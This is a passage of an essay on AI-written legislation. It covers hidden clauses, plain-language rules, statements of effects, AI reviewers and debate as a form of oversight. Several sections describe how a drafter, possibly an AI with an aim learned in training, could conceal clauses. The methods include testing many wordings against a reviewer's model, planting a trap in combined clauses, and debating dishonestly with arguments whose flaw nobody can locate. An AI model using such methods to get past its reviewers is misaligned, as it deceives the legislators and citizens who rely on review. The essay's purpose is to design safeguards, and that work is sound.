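Amy McKay, the political scientist who traced lobbyists' comments into health care amendments, coined "microlegislation" for small provisions that serve narrow interests. A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security argued that AI would make these provisions easier to write and harder to spot. It described a hypothetical system in which a language model would write small changes to a bill and estimate whether a reader would recognize each one as substantive. An economic model would calculate each change's value to a client, and another program would identify which legislators to approach. The system could generate millions of amendments and keep the few likely to bring a large gain with little chance of being noticed.

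The essay called AI-assisted lobbying hypothetical, but it relied on McKay's research to argue that software could predict which amendments would succeed. In *Stealth Lobbying*, McKay (2022) used legislators' schedules, fundraising events and lobbyists' donations to trace influence over the Affordable Care Act. She compared the written requests of 866 groups with the 564 committee amendments, partly with plagiarism-detection software to find shared wording.

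A group that asked for an amendment had a predicted 7 percent chance of getting it without campaign contributions and a 26 percent chance with them, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Money was more closely linked to results at the amendment stage, which few people watch, than in public votes and floor debate. Money also mattered more when legislators had no strong preference.

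These findings support the idea that lobbyists do best where scrutiny is weakest. They don't show that anyone missed a clause, because the study measured requests and money, not what other senators noticed. Some groups may also have given money to senators who already agreed with them. Even with a 26 percent chance of success, about three in four requests failed, so the results would help a lobbyist choose among hundreds of requests but would be little help in predicting whether any one would succeed.

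Cheaper drafting matters most where drafting is a large part of the cost. Suppose a clause has a 2 percent chance of becoming law, and it costs $20,000 to draft and another $20,000 to persuade a legislator to offer it. A client should pay only if the clause would be worth more than $2 million once enacted. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $20, the threshold falls to about $1 million, because persuasion still costs $20,000. But if no one has to pay to persuade the legislator, the same cut lowers the threshold from $1 million to $1,000, and many small favors become worth pursuing.

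The 2023 essay acknowledges that AI cannot give lobbyists access or money. It predicts the biggest change in state and local legislatures, where elections are cheap and a lobbyist with AI could work in many places at once. Those bodies also have fewer people to check what they receive. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator who drafts with language models, told Transformer that policy staff worry about lobbyists handing AI-written text straight to a committee, which might pass it without a lawyer reviewing it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

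### More complicated laws

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to make legislation more complex as well as cheaper to draft. A model can write about crop machinery and street lighting equally well, and it can handle more detail than a human drafter. Legislators already want more detail when they distrust the officials who will carry out a law. Research that Sanders and Schneier cite found that major US laws were 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

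*AI-Generated Law* warns that a drafter could write thousands of special cases for one rule and hide a preference in some of them. This is possible because a general principle often leaves choices open. "Fair notice" could mean two days or thirty, and a drafter who sets a different period for each of a thousand situations makes a thousand choices that few people will compare. Special cases can therefore matter even when they apply the principle faithfully. A reader commenting on the essay had objected that the principle alone would do in that situation, and that special cases that apply it badly just make a poor law. A longer text also gives clauses more ways to combine. There are 1.3 million possible groups of three among 200 clauses, and 166 million among 1,000.

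Sanders and Schneier nevertheless consider the risks of AI-written law "not dramatically different from what we endure today", since lobbyists already steer policy and people already write bad laws. That view is reasonable for a tool that follows a person's instructions, but less reassuring if the tool can introduce an aim of its own.

### Instruction, training and error

Suppose an AI system drafts an amendment that counts 48 hours of silence as acceptance. A company may have told it to include the clause. The model may have learned in training to favor such clauses. Or it may have left out a requirement to reply by mistake. The text would be identical in all three cases, but each calls for a different safeguard.

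When a person is behind the clause, the best safeguard is a record of who asked for what. Sponsors could publish their instructions to the drafter with the draft. The 2023 essay suggests requiring lobbyists to publish, within days, a summary of what they asked policymakers for and why. Someone could evade either rule by using a second chatbot in private and pasting in the result, and the essay argues that nobody will be able to detect such mixed human and AI work from the text alone. A sponsor should therefore have to explain each clause, whoever wrote it, and answer for the explanation.

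Published instructions would not reveal a preference that came from training. Priestley worries that an AI company could shape a model's drafts to suit its own policy interests. When she asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence of risks. But a company could leave those answers alone and still bias how the model words a definition. Bias can also arise unintentionally. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that models learn from existing laws, so they may repeat old habits.

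Reviewers can guard against a trained preference by giving the same instructions to models from several developers and comparing the drafts. A clause that only one model includes deserves a closer look. The comparison fails if all the models learned the same preference from similar data, which is one reason to also examine a model's internal computations. Researchers have observed models hiding aims in experiments, but not in an enacted law.

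Plain error is the easiest of these problems to address, because nobody is trying to evade the checks. Lawyers can verify citations, and software can flag an item that is missing from one version of a list but present in another. The House already has a program that shows how a bill would change existing law, and it returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence.

Reviewers can also look for a pattern across many drafts. Suppose they find 40 ambiguous clauses that could favor either companies or consumers. If the ambiguities were independent accidents, equally likely to favor either side, about 20 would favor companies, and the chance of 31 or more doing so would be roughly 1 in 3,000. Such a result would point to a bias but would not show whether it came from instructions or training. The test would also miss a single planted clause in otherwise unbiased drafts.

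### A drafter far more capable than its readers

Compared with the people who approve its text, a much more capable drafter could search more combinations of clauses, predict more accurately what reviewers will read, and foresee more of the conditions under which a rule will apply.

There is some evidence for search. Fratrič and colleagues built a prototype that identified a tax scheme, though they already knew about the scheme. It is an inference that a drafter could find new combinations of provisions in a whole legal code and recognize which of them mattered.

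The claim that AI can predict what readers will miss is also an inference. The 2023 essay argues that models that summarize long documents well should be able to judge what a human reader will find in them. But Legis1 reports that when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, checked 3,000 AI-written bill summaries, fewer than 3 percent met its accuracy standards. That weakens the essay's argument for the models involved, but better models might still be able to predict what readers will miss, and a drafter could learn which headings people skip without being able to summarize a bill perfectly.

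Even a modest skill of this kind would be valuable to a drafter with something to hide. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a clause, the chance that at least one notices is 89 percent. If the drafter finds wording that cuts each reviewer's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. A drafter could try a thousand wordings and keep the one with the lowest predicted chance of discovery. (Its choice might be worse than it looks, since the lowest of a thousand rough predictions is probably too low.)

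Drafters already use AI to prepare for a review whose rules they know. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a group of House Republicans used a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot" to write legislation that would comply with the Byrd rule. It quotes a summary of their plan, which said the tool would help "preempt Democrat challenges". Writing a bill to satisfy a published rule is not improper, but the same method could produce a clause that passes a known test and still does what the test was meant to prevent.

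Better foresight is the most speculative advantage. Some deferred effects are easy for anyone to predict, such as what inflation will do to a fixed threshold. Others depend on elections, court decisions or inventions, which may be hard for any drafter to predict. An AI drafting rules for AI agents might have an easier task. If the agents run on models similar to its own, it could predict how they would interpret "accepted" by considering how it would interpret the word. Ratifiers would have to test the agents to find out.

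### Ability without a motive

None of these abilities gives a drafter a reason to conceal anything. A capable system might have no goal beyond writing the law its users asked for, and its foresight would then help them. It could warn them that a threshold will shrink with inflation or that three clauses together treat silence as consent. It would also probably make fewer mistakes than the human drafters in Estonia did. Ratifiers who refused its help would risk more accidental errors to avoid a danger that might not exist.

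Fewer accidents would change how ratifiers should interpret a surprise, though. Suppose human drafters cause 20 surprises a year by accident and plant one deliberately. A surprise then has a 1 in 21 chance of being deliberate. If AI drafters cause only one by accident and still plant one, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Ratifiers would face fewer bad clauses, but they would have much less reason to accept that a particular one was a mistake.

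The abilities that help a drafter hide a clause can also help a reviewer find it. Sanders and Schneier say AI tools for analyzing legislation could find loopholes or craft them. Estonia's prime minister has encouraged his parliament to consider AI checks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that an AI tool built by a member of the public had flagged the problem with the casino tax. But that tool was looking for a mistake, and nobody had chosen the wording to evade it.

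## Plain-language rules and statements of effect

Ratifiers who cannot work out every consequence of a draft can require someone to explain it to them. The term "plain-language rule" covers three different requirements of this kind. The draft itself may have to use plain wording, it may need an accompanying plain summary, or it may need a statement of effects, which lists what each clause changes, for whom and when.

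Plain wording helps when a difficult sentence hides a clause's effect. A summary helps when the clause is deep in a long document, because a reader who never reaches page 600 may still read a one-line description of it. A statement of effects helps when readers can read the words but can't tell what follows from them, as with most effects that are deferred or that come from several provisions combined.

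| Requirement | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | An exception in the middle of a very long sentence | West Virginia's English-language rider, which was in the wrong bill |
| Plain summary | The West Virginia rider | The untaxed casinos in Estonia, if the summary only repeated the new rate |
| Statement of effects | The falling real value of the Social Security tax thresholds | The growth of 401(k) plans, which nobody foresaw |

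An entry in a statement of effects can be short. For the 2025 limit on deducting gambling losses, it could have read, "From 2026, someone who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 in a year will owe tax on $10,000." Senator Cornyn could have learned what the limit did from that sentence.

### Why legal text is hard to read

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson (2022) compared contracts with nine other genres of English. Contracts had far more passive verbs, rare words, unusual capitals and center-embedded clauses (clauses placed in the middle of other clauses). The researchers then tested how well 184 people understood and remembered contract excerpts written with or without these features.

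MIT News' *Objection* reproduces a typical sentence from the study. The sentence starts with "any payment or benefit by the Company", then defines "Total Payments" for 22 words before reaching the verb, so a reader has to remember the subject throughout the definition. Moving such definitions into separate sentences improved recall and understanding the most. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped, but passive verbs and capital letters made no difference.

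Nonlawyers recalled about 38 percent of the original contracts and 45 to 50 percent of the plain versions, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. In a later experiment, 105 US lawyers recalled about 45 percent of the originals and just over 50 percent of the plain versions. Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written and equally enforceable. The benefit does not seem to depend on reading skill, since an earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, found no evidence that legal wording hurt people with less language experience more than others.

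Plain wording therefore makes it only modestly harder to conceal a provision in difficult language. Even with the plain version, nonlawyers forgot at least half of a short excerpt. The two versions were also designed to have the same meaning, so the experiments measured how well people took in the explicit content of a clause, not whether they noticed a consequence it left unstated.

Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the study of lawyers used unusually bad legalese. One excerpt contained the word "scienter", which he found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. Rewriting an ordinary contract might therefore help less than it did in the study. He also objects that the excerpt he saw left out phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", whose meaning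 parties dispute in court. The researchers could hardly have included them, because a plain version would have had to choose one of the disputed meanings.

A drafter can exploit this, because anyone who "simplifies" an ambiguous rule has to decide what it means and can choose the meaning they prefer. The 1999 copyright amendment settled one disputed question this way, and a project to put all the rules for AI agents into plain language could settle hundreds.

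Convoluted wording is also weak evidence that a drafter is hiding something. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, asked 200 people to write either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. Another 80 wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of one for foreign visitors. In both experiments, people embedded more clauses when writing a law, although they had no reason to confuse anyone. Adding details to an earlier draft did not make their writing measurably more convoluted than starting from scratch. The researchers suggest that people use this style to sound authoritative, much as they might make a magic spell rhyme. If plain wording became the norm, though, convoluted sentences would at least be easier to notice.

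### What plain-language laws have changed

The U.S. *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents that people need to get benefits, file taxes or comply with the law. It excludes regulations, does not cover statutes, and bars courts from reviewing whether agencies comply. *Plain Language Prospects in American Public Law* (Jones, 2013) found that the United States had no official policy on plain language in federal statutes, unlike many other countries.

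Earlier efforts had little visible effect on statutes. *So much for plain language* compared every law Congress passed from 1951 to 2009 with four other genres from the same years, using about 225 million words in all. Features that make text hard to read had not meaningfully declined since the plain-language movement began, and some had become more common. The data end just before the 2010 act, which does not cover statutes and so should not be expected to have changed them. Martínez and colleagues later found that the 2021 edition of the US Code still had several times as many embedded clauses as ordinary genres, but the Code contains laws of all ages, so this is weak evidence about recent drafting.

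Other plain-language laws have stronger penalties. *A Primer on Plain Language Laws*, by the editing-software company WordRake, counts 998 such laws across the United States and says some make a noncompliant document void. New Zealand's government, however, wants to repeal the country's Plain Language Act of 2022, which applies to public service agencies. The Public Service Commission's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill Approval for Introduction* gives the cost of compliance, especially reporting, as a reason.

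### Summaries that repeat the clause

A clause can pass any readability test and still have an effect that readers miss. For example, the three invented clauses on delegates were short and used ordinary words, but together they treated silence as consent, which simpler wording would not have revealed.

A summary has the same weakness if its author only restates the text. New Zealand attaches an explanatory note to each bill, and the note its Parliament published with the plain-language repeal reads, "Clause 3 repeals the Plain Language Act 2022." This is accurate and clear, but a reader must look up the 2022 act to learn which duties will end. If the same person or AI system writes both the clause and the summary, the summary is likely to omit anything the writer overlooked or hid in the clause.

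In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested an AI prototype for writing these notes. The prototype read an amendment bill alongside the act it would change and described each clause. *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, by the office's contractor Catalyst, reports that the company tried models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, then trained one of the smallest on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation. Drafters could generate several versions of a note and had to review the result.

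The model wrote much better summaries when it received one small section at a time than when it received a whole bill. Working by section may be the right way to get accurate notes, but it makes the combined effects of clauses harder to find. A model given clause C without clauses A and B can describe it perfectly but cannot detect that silent residents will lose their protection. Accurate notes on single clauses therefore don't amount to a statement of what the whole bill does. Ordinary software supplied some context from the existing act, and larger or newer models may handle a whole bill better.

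The trial also found that larger models generally wrote better drafts but made mistakes that were harder to catch, according to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws*. Catalyst worried that people might trust the larger models too much. The office did not measure whether the notes saved time or helped anyone understand a bill, so the trial shows little beyond a model's ability to produce a usable first draft under supervision.

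Some summaries are meant to persuade as well as inform. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told Transformer that she uses AI to condense long bills into a few sentences describing a problem and how the bill addresses it. She shows these to colleagues whose support she wants. This is legitimate, but a sponsor's case for a bill will naturally focus on the effects the sponsor intends.

### Who writes the statement of effects

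New Zealand came closer to statements of effect with the disclosure statements that accompanied most government bills from 2013 to June 2026. These covered the policy's aims, the consultation behind it, and any significant powers or unusual features, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Disclosure statements for government legislation*. Unlike a note that restates every clause in order, they drew attention to clauses that might need explaining. But they were not designed to list who would gain, who would lose and when.

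The department responsible for a bill wrote the bill's disclosure statement, and the Parliamentary Counsel Office only published it. For one of its own bills, the Parliamentary Counsel Office (2025) certified that the information was complete and accurate "to the best of its knowledge and understanding". A department can honestly certify this even if it has missed an effect. Supporters of the 1999 sound-recordings clause might have written an honest statement that listed no effects.

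It would be better for someone other than the drafter to write the statement, working from the final text without seeing the sponsor's explanation. The sponsor could then reply, and ratifiers would know to examine the clauses whose effects the two disagreed about. People who expect to lose from the change could also add entries, though that would not help those who do not yet know it will affect them.

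Ignoring a disclosure duty often has no legal consequence. New Zealand replaced disclosure statements with "consistency assessments" in July 2026. A law passed there in November 2025 sets principles for good lawmaking and requires politicians to explain breaches, but courts cannot enforce the principles, according to RNZ's *Controversial Regulatory Standards Bill passes third reading* (2025). Politicians may still comply to avoid embarrassment, but that is a weak deterrent for a drafter who expects nobody to notice an effect.

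### Doctrines against surprising terms

Contract law already has remedies for terms that people accepted without knowing about them. Such terms are common because everyday business requires consumers to sign agreements they have not read (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2023). Most people regard consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to terms they negotiated.

Under section 305c of the German Civil Code (Gesetze im Internet, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB)*), a standard business term does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual in the circumstances that the other party had no reason to expect it. Courts must consider the contract's outward appearance in particular, so an ordinary term can become surprising if the drafter puts it under the wrong heading. Courts must also resolve doubts about an ambiguous standard term against the business that used it, and neither rule requires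 proof that anyone meant to deceive.

American law has a similar idea in section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law that binds courts only where they adopt it. Under this section, a term drops out of the agreement if the business has reason to believe that the customer would not have signed had they known about it. Under the official commentary, a court can infer such a reason if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or if it defeats the main purpose of the deal. Arizona's courts have used the rule in insurance cases, but it has had much less influence in most other states.

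This is close to the distinction between riders worth −3 and those worth −12. A customer who would have disliked a term is still bound by it unless they would have refused to sign because of it. The German test can remove even the −3 term, because it depends only on whether the term was surprising.

Courts have a weaker tool for statutes. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), industry groups argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider costs when it set national air quality standards. The relevant section of the Clean Air Act required standards that would protect public health and did not mention costs. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the US Supreme Court that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and the Court refused to find such an important instruction in vague phrases about health and safety.

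The presumption is doubtful as a description of how Congress behaves, given the 1999 copyright amendment and the 2006 clause on US attorneys. It works better as a rule of interpretation, because it prevents a drafter from benefiting from vague wording in a minor clause. But it does not let a court ignore clear words. The copyright amendment added sound recordings to a list by name, so a judge would have found it hard to apply the presumption there.

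The Court took this view of clear language in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees, though few people in 1964 expected that result. The employers argued that Congress does not hide elephants in mouseholes, but Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the ban was a broad and major provision, not a mousehole. Ratifiers who want protection against unexpected effects of clear words need a rule that explicitly provides it.

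### Suspending an effect that the statement left out

One possible rule would give the statement of effects legal force. Ratifiers would vote on the text and the statement together. Afterward, anyone affected by the change could challenge it before an independent court or panel by showing that the text has an important effect that the statement did not disclose. If the challenge succeeded, the disclosed effects would remain in force, but the undisclosed effect would be suspended until ratifiers approved it in a separate vote.

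Suppose this rule had applied in 1999, and the statement had said the sound-recordings clause was technical and had no effect on anyone's rights. When a record company later relied on the clause to stop a musician from reclaiming a recording, the musician could have produced the statement. The panel would then have decided whether the clause had changed the law, regardless of anyone's motive. If it found that the clause had, it would have suspended the change. If it found that recordings had been works made for hire all along, the musician would have lost under the old law.

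The rule also changes who needs to win a vote. Opponents of the gambling limit had to get a repeal through Congress, but once an effect is suspended, its supporters have to win a majority.

Whether this would deter a drafter depends largely on how soon somebody finds the effect. Suppose a clause is worth 100 a year to its sponsor for ten years, with a 90 percent chance of passing if the effect is hidden and a 30 percent chance if the statement discloses it. Without the rule, and assuming nobody repeals the clause, hiding is worth 900 on average and disclosure 300. If a challenge ends the hidden effect after two years, hiding is worth only 180, so disclosure is better for the sponsor. Hiding is worth more than disclosure only if the effect lasts longer than three years and four months.

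Making the sponsor repay past gains would strengthen the deterrent, but the gains may have gone to people who relied on the text in good faith. Some effects are hard to reverse, such as the construction of a building under a protected permit. If an AI drafter favored a clause because of its training, there may be no sponsor to deter, but the rule could still limit the damage after someone found the effect.

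### The cost to people who rely on the text

Under this rule, people who wanted to know their rights would have to read the statement as well as the text, and guess whether a panel would consider an effect important. Anyone who lost an argument about what a clause meant could then argue that the statement had not disclosed that meaning.

Useful effects that nobody foresaw could be suspended too. A challenger might have had Ted Benna's 401(k) plan suspended in 1980, since no statement from 1978 would have listed it. The protection the Court recognized in *Bostock* might also have required a new vote. People often choose broad principles to cover cases they have not thought of. A ban on deceiving non-principals would be much less useful if it covered only the deceptions on a list.

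Ratifiers could let drafters describe a clause as deliberately open-ended in the statement of effect, but every drafter would then want to do so. Ratifiers could instead exempt effects that nobody could have foreseen. That would protect Benna's plan, but it would lead to long disputes about what a drafter could have foreseen, and a highly capable AI drafter might have foreseen a great deal.

A deadline for challenges would give people some certainty. But if it ran for five years from ratification, a drafter could delay an effect until the sixth year. Counting the five years from when the effect first appears would be safer, although it would leave some clauses open to challenge for decades.

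### Statements that never end

If drafters lose any effect they leave out of the statement, they have a strong reason to list everything. An amendment with 200 clauses and 25 possible effects listed for each would produce a statement with 5,000 entries. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 80 hours. Ratifiers would then approve the statement the way consumers accept standard terms, without reading it, and could miss an important effect.

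Vague entries should therefore not count as disclosure. "May affect third parties", for example, leaves out who is affected, what changes and when. The panel could also follow the German approach and consider how the statement looks to a reader. It would then treat an effect as missing if it was stated where a reader would be unlikely to look.

A page limit would do more, because the largest effects would have to appear in a two-page summary, with the smaller ones in an annex. Listing an effect in the annex would protect it only if it was in fact small. Sponsors and opponents would argue about which effects were largest, but they would do so before the vote. A sponsor whose amendment had too many large effects to fit in two pages would have to divide it into several amendments.

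## Using other AI systems to review the draft

Writing an honest statement of effects requires finding the effects first, and a long draft may take more reading than any person has time for. People can ask an AI reviewer, meaning an AI system separate from the drafter, to find problems in the draft. In January 2026 Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, tried this on the law that had left online casinos untaxed. He gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether they contained inconsistencies. According to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, both found the problem immediately.

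### Estonia's mistake-finder

Ilves then built a public tool, Apsakaleidja ("mistake-finder"), in three or four hours spread over a day. Estonia's parliament publishes draft bills in machine-readable form, so the tool can collect and check every one. ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* reports that it looks for broken references, inconsistent use of defined terms, arithmetic errors, impossible dates and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum. Officials told Ilves they had already used the tool to correct slips in bills they were working on.

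His first test was easier than a real review because he knew the text contained an error and supplied both documents needed to see it. The test also could not show how often the same models would report a problem in a sound law.

The tool had a harder job because at launch it read only draft bills, not existing law. From the gambling bill alone, it could have noticed the extra word in one year's tax rate, but not that the word left casino games without a rate. Ilves listed comparison with existing law among the next steps.

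He also admitted that some of the "high risk" warnings were "very pedantic", since the ratings came from a very simple prompt. Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, which summarizes a WIRED article, says the tool rated 102 of the 112 bills on its list as high risk. A legislator who used that rating to decide what to read could have skipped only ten bills. The summary also says a gambling operator's legal adviser had found the casino error first.

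### How many planted flaws AI reviewers find

A better test would mix texts with known flaws and texts without, and would not tell the reviewer which were which. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to plant about 24,000 flaws in more than 7,500 versions of real American contracts. There were five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and outright inconsistency. Each kind could conflict either with another part of the contract or with the law, making ten categories. Three language-processing researchers checked a sample of the flaws and accepted nearly 99 percent of them as real contradictions.

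The first task was to detect whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The models received the original contract alongside the altered one, which should have made this easy. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92 percent of the altered contracts in the larger of two sets, but only about 49 percent of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 95 percent of the contracts with no discrepancy. Its overall accuracy was about 48 percent, slightly lower than if it had flagged every contract.

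In the smaller set, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 94 percent of the contracts with a structural flaw that caused an internal conflict, but only 63 percent of those that omitted something the law required. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 60 percent of the clean contracts, so it was close to guessing on legal omissions. An omission leaves no odd wording to notice, so a reviewer can detect it only by knowing what should be there.

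In another task, the models had to locate and explain each flaw. Their explanations scored around 4 out of 5 for clarity but only around 2 for completeness, and the models named the right law less than 14 percent of the time. A ratifier could easily find such an explanation convincing without knowing what it left out.

All four models in the study were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current reviewer can do. The study also tested each flaw in isolation, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could find a combination effect.

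Reviewers can also have a model search for specific kinds of clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models could find 41 kinds of clause in 102 contracts and report when a kind was absent. In August 2025, the four commercial models wrongly reported in 1 to 7 percent of cases that there was no such clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake least often but had the lowest overall score of the four, apparently because it too often quoted a clause when none was relevant. The models did worse on rare or long clauses, where a drafter might hide a provision.

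The most recent scores, from October 2026, come from *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026), which gave models single clauses from the Japanese government's model contracts and asked them to advise a start-up on the risks. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5 percent of the points in the official commentary on those clauses. The open models, all far smaller, covered 17 to 27 percent. Opus also wrote the checklists and graded the answers, so its own score may be too high. But a lawyer could leave out some of the commentary's points and still notice everything dangerous in a clause.

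One of those clauses required a company to get consent before using a licensed trademark in certain new ways. The clause exists because, under Japanese law, anyone can seek to cancel a trademark registration if a licensee misuses the mark. Opus identified this risk, but Shin's own small model wrote a fluent review about royalties and quality control that never mentioned it.

Shin also trained a small model to review 322 sound clauses into which he had inserted one-sided terms of 26 kinds, such as unlimited liability for one party. The model's score on the commentary test rose only from 24.0 to 24.2 percent. This was one small model, but the result suggests that reviewers trained or certified on planted flaws may still miss other kinds, which a drafter who means to hide something is free to choose.

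### What a warning is worth

Suppose a draft of 200 clauses contains one hidden clause, and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of hidden clauses and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The reviewer will raise about ten false alarms, so each flag has about an 8 percent chance of being right (0.9 divided by 10.85). The reviewer is still useful, because reading about 11 clauses closely is much less work than reading 200.

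AI review is less useful for combinations of clauses. With the same error rates, a search of all 19,900 pairs of clauses would produce about 995 false alarms. At an hour each, people would need about 25 working weeks to check them. Searching only the 600 pairs connected on a dependency map would produce about 30 false alarms.

Most drafts presumably contain no hidden clause. If one in 50 does, people will see about 500 false alarms for every hidden clause, and only about 0.2 percent of flags will be correct. After checking hundreds of harmless clauses, people may start ignoring the flags, and the hidden clause will then pass even though the reviewer flagged it.

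A different kind of check might raise fewer false alarms. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and AI models to predict it from the rest of the text. In August 2026 they reported that the models were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for experienced lawyers. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when it was unusual.

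A reviewer could therefore mask each clause of a draft in turn, predict it, and flag the clauses that differ from the prediction. If the reviewer correctly predicted 98 percent of ordinary clauses and 60 percent of unusual ones, it would raise about four false alarms in the 200-clause draft. But it would catch an unusual concealed clause only 40 percent of the time, and it would usually miss one that looked ordinary.

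### When many reviewers share one model

Ratifiers who use two reviewers can examine every clause that either one flags or only those that both flag. The table shows the results for the same 200-clause draft. In the last two rows, the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's misses and half of its false alarms.

| Which clauses people examine | Chance of catching the hidden clause | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
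|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a single reviewer | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Flagged by either of two independent reviewers | 99% | 19 | 5% |
| Flagged by both independent reviewers | 81% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Flagged by either of two reviewers that share half their errors | 95% | 15 | 6% |
| Flagged by both reviewers that share half their errors | 85% | 5 | 15% |

Two independent reviewers both miss the hidden clause only 1 percent of the time, but two reviewers who share half their errors both miss it 5 percent of the time. Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If both reviewers flag a clause, it is more likely than not to be the hidden one when their errors are independent, but the chance is about one in seven when they share errors.

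If every ratifier had an AI agent, each agent could read the draft before the vote. Out of a thousand independent agents, about 900 would flag the hidden clause and about 50 would flag a harmless one. Counting the flags would almost eliminate both misses and false alarms.

The count would mean much less if all thousand agents ran on the same model. In the extreme case, where they all reach the same conclusions, they would all flag the same ten harmless clauses, and there would be a 10 percent chance that none flagged the hidden one. A ratifier might think a thousand readers had cleared the draft, although it had in effect been reviewed only once.

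Real agents would fall between these extremes. Each would have different information about its principal and might check for different harms. Suppose that half of a model's misses are blind spots shared by every agent running on it, while the other half vary from agent to agent. Adding agents would then reduce the chance that every agent misses the clause from 10 percent to about 5 percent, but no further. Adding a second model with different blind spots would help more than adding more copies of the first.

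In Shin's tests on the Japanese bar exam, taking the most common answer from four runs of the same model raised scores by 3 to 22 points out of 175. The gain was smallest when the runs already agreed. Asking a model to check its own answers against the cited laws did not help. Of 1,232 answers, 38 changed from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong.

It is less clear how often different companies' models make the same mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models kept giving the same answer, but most of those answers were correct, so the agreement alone doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes. A better measure would be how often a second model is wrong when the first one is.

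These figures apply only if the drafter did not choose the wording to evade review. If the drafter can test wordings on the reviewer's model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, it will need about ten attempts on average. The same wording may then get past every agent that uses that model. Getting past three independent models at once would take about a thousand attempts, which a computer could still make. Ratifiers would be better protected if at least one reviewer ran on a model that the drafter could not query.

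### Debate before a human judge

People also need a way to tell a good warning from a bad one without redoing the whole review. One method is debate, in which one AI system attacks the draft, another defends it, and a human judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that before people rely on any answer, the process will have led someone to fully understand why it is correct.

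In the example of the three invented clauses on delegates, the critic claims that a resident who does nothing can end up bearing a cost. The defender replies that costs require consent. The critic points out that clause B gives the resident a default delegate and clause C requires that delegate to accept. The defender answers that a delegate's acceptance is not the resident's consent, and the critic quotes clause A, under which it can be. The judge has to read only three short clauses out of 200. A critic making a false claim would soon run out of clauses to quote.

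A defender might try to evade objections by giving "consent" one meaning early in the debate and another later. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) suggested saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about how the debate has developed since. Ratifiers could question a drafting system in the same way, asking separate copies what "accepted" covers before any of them has information about why the answer matters.

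### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A critic can prove that a draft contains a trap by showing one route to the harm. Proving that there is no trap is much harder, because the defender has to rule out every possible combination of clauses. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

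They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very long number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but no known practical method can find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors. The debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits each range again. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct.

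The judge cannot simply side with a critic who suspects an error somewhere in a long argument, because a dishonest critic could claim the same about a sound one. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to recognize the trick with RSA-2048, but they built similar arguments without such an obvious giveaway for every physics question they were studying.

Their method was to choose a related claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

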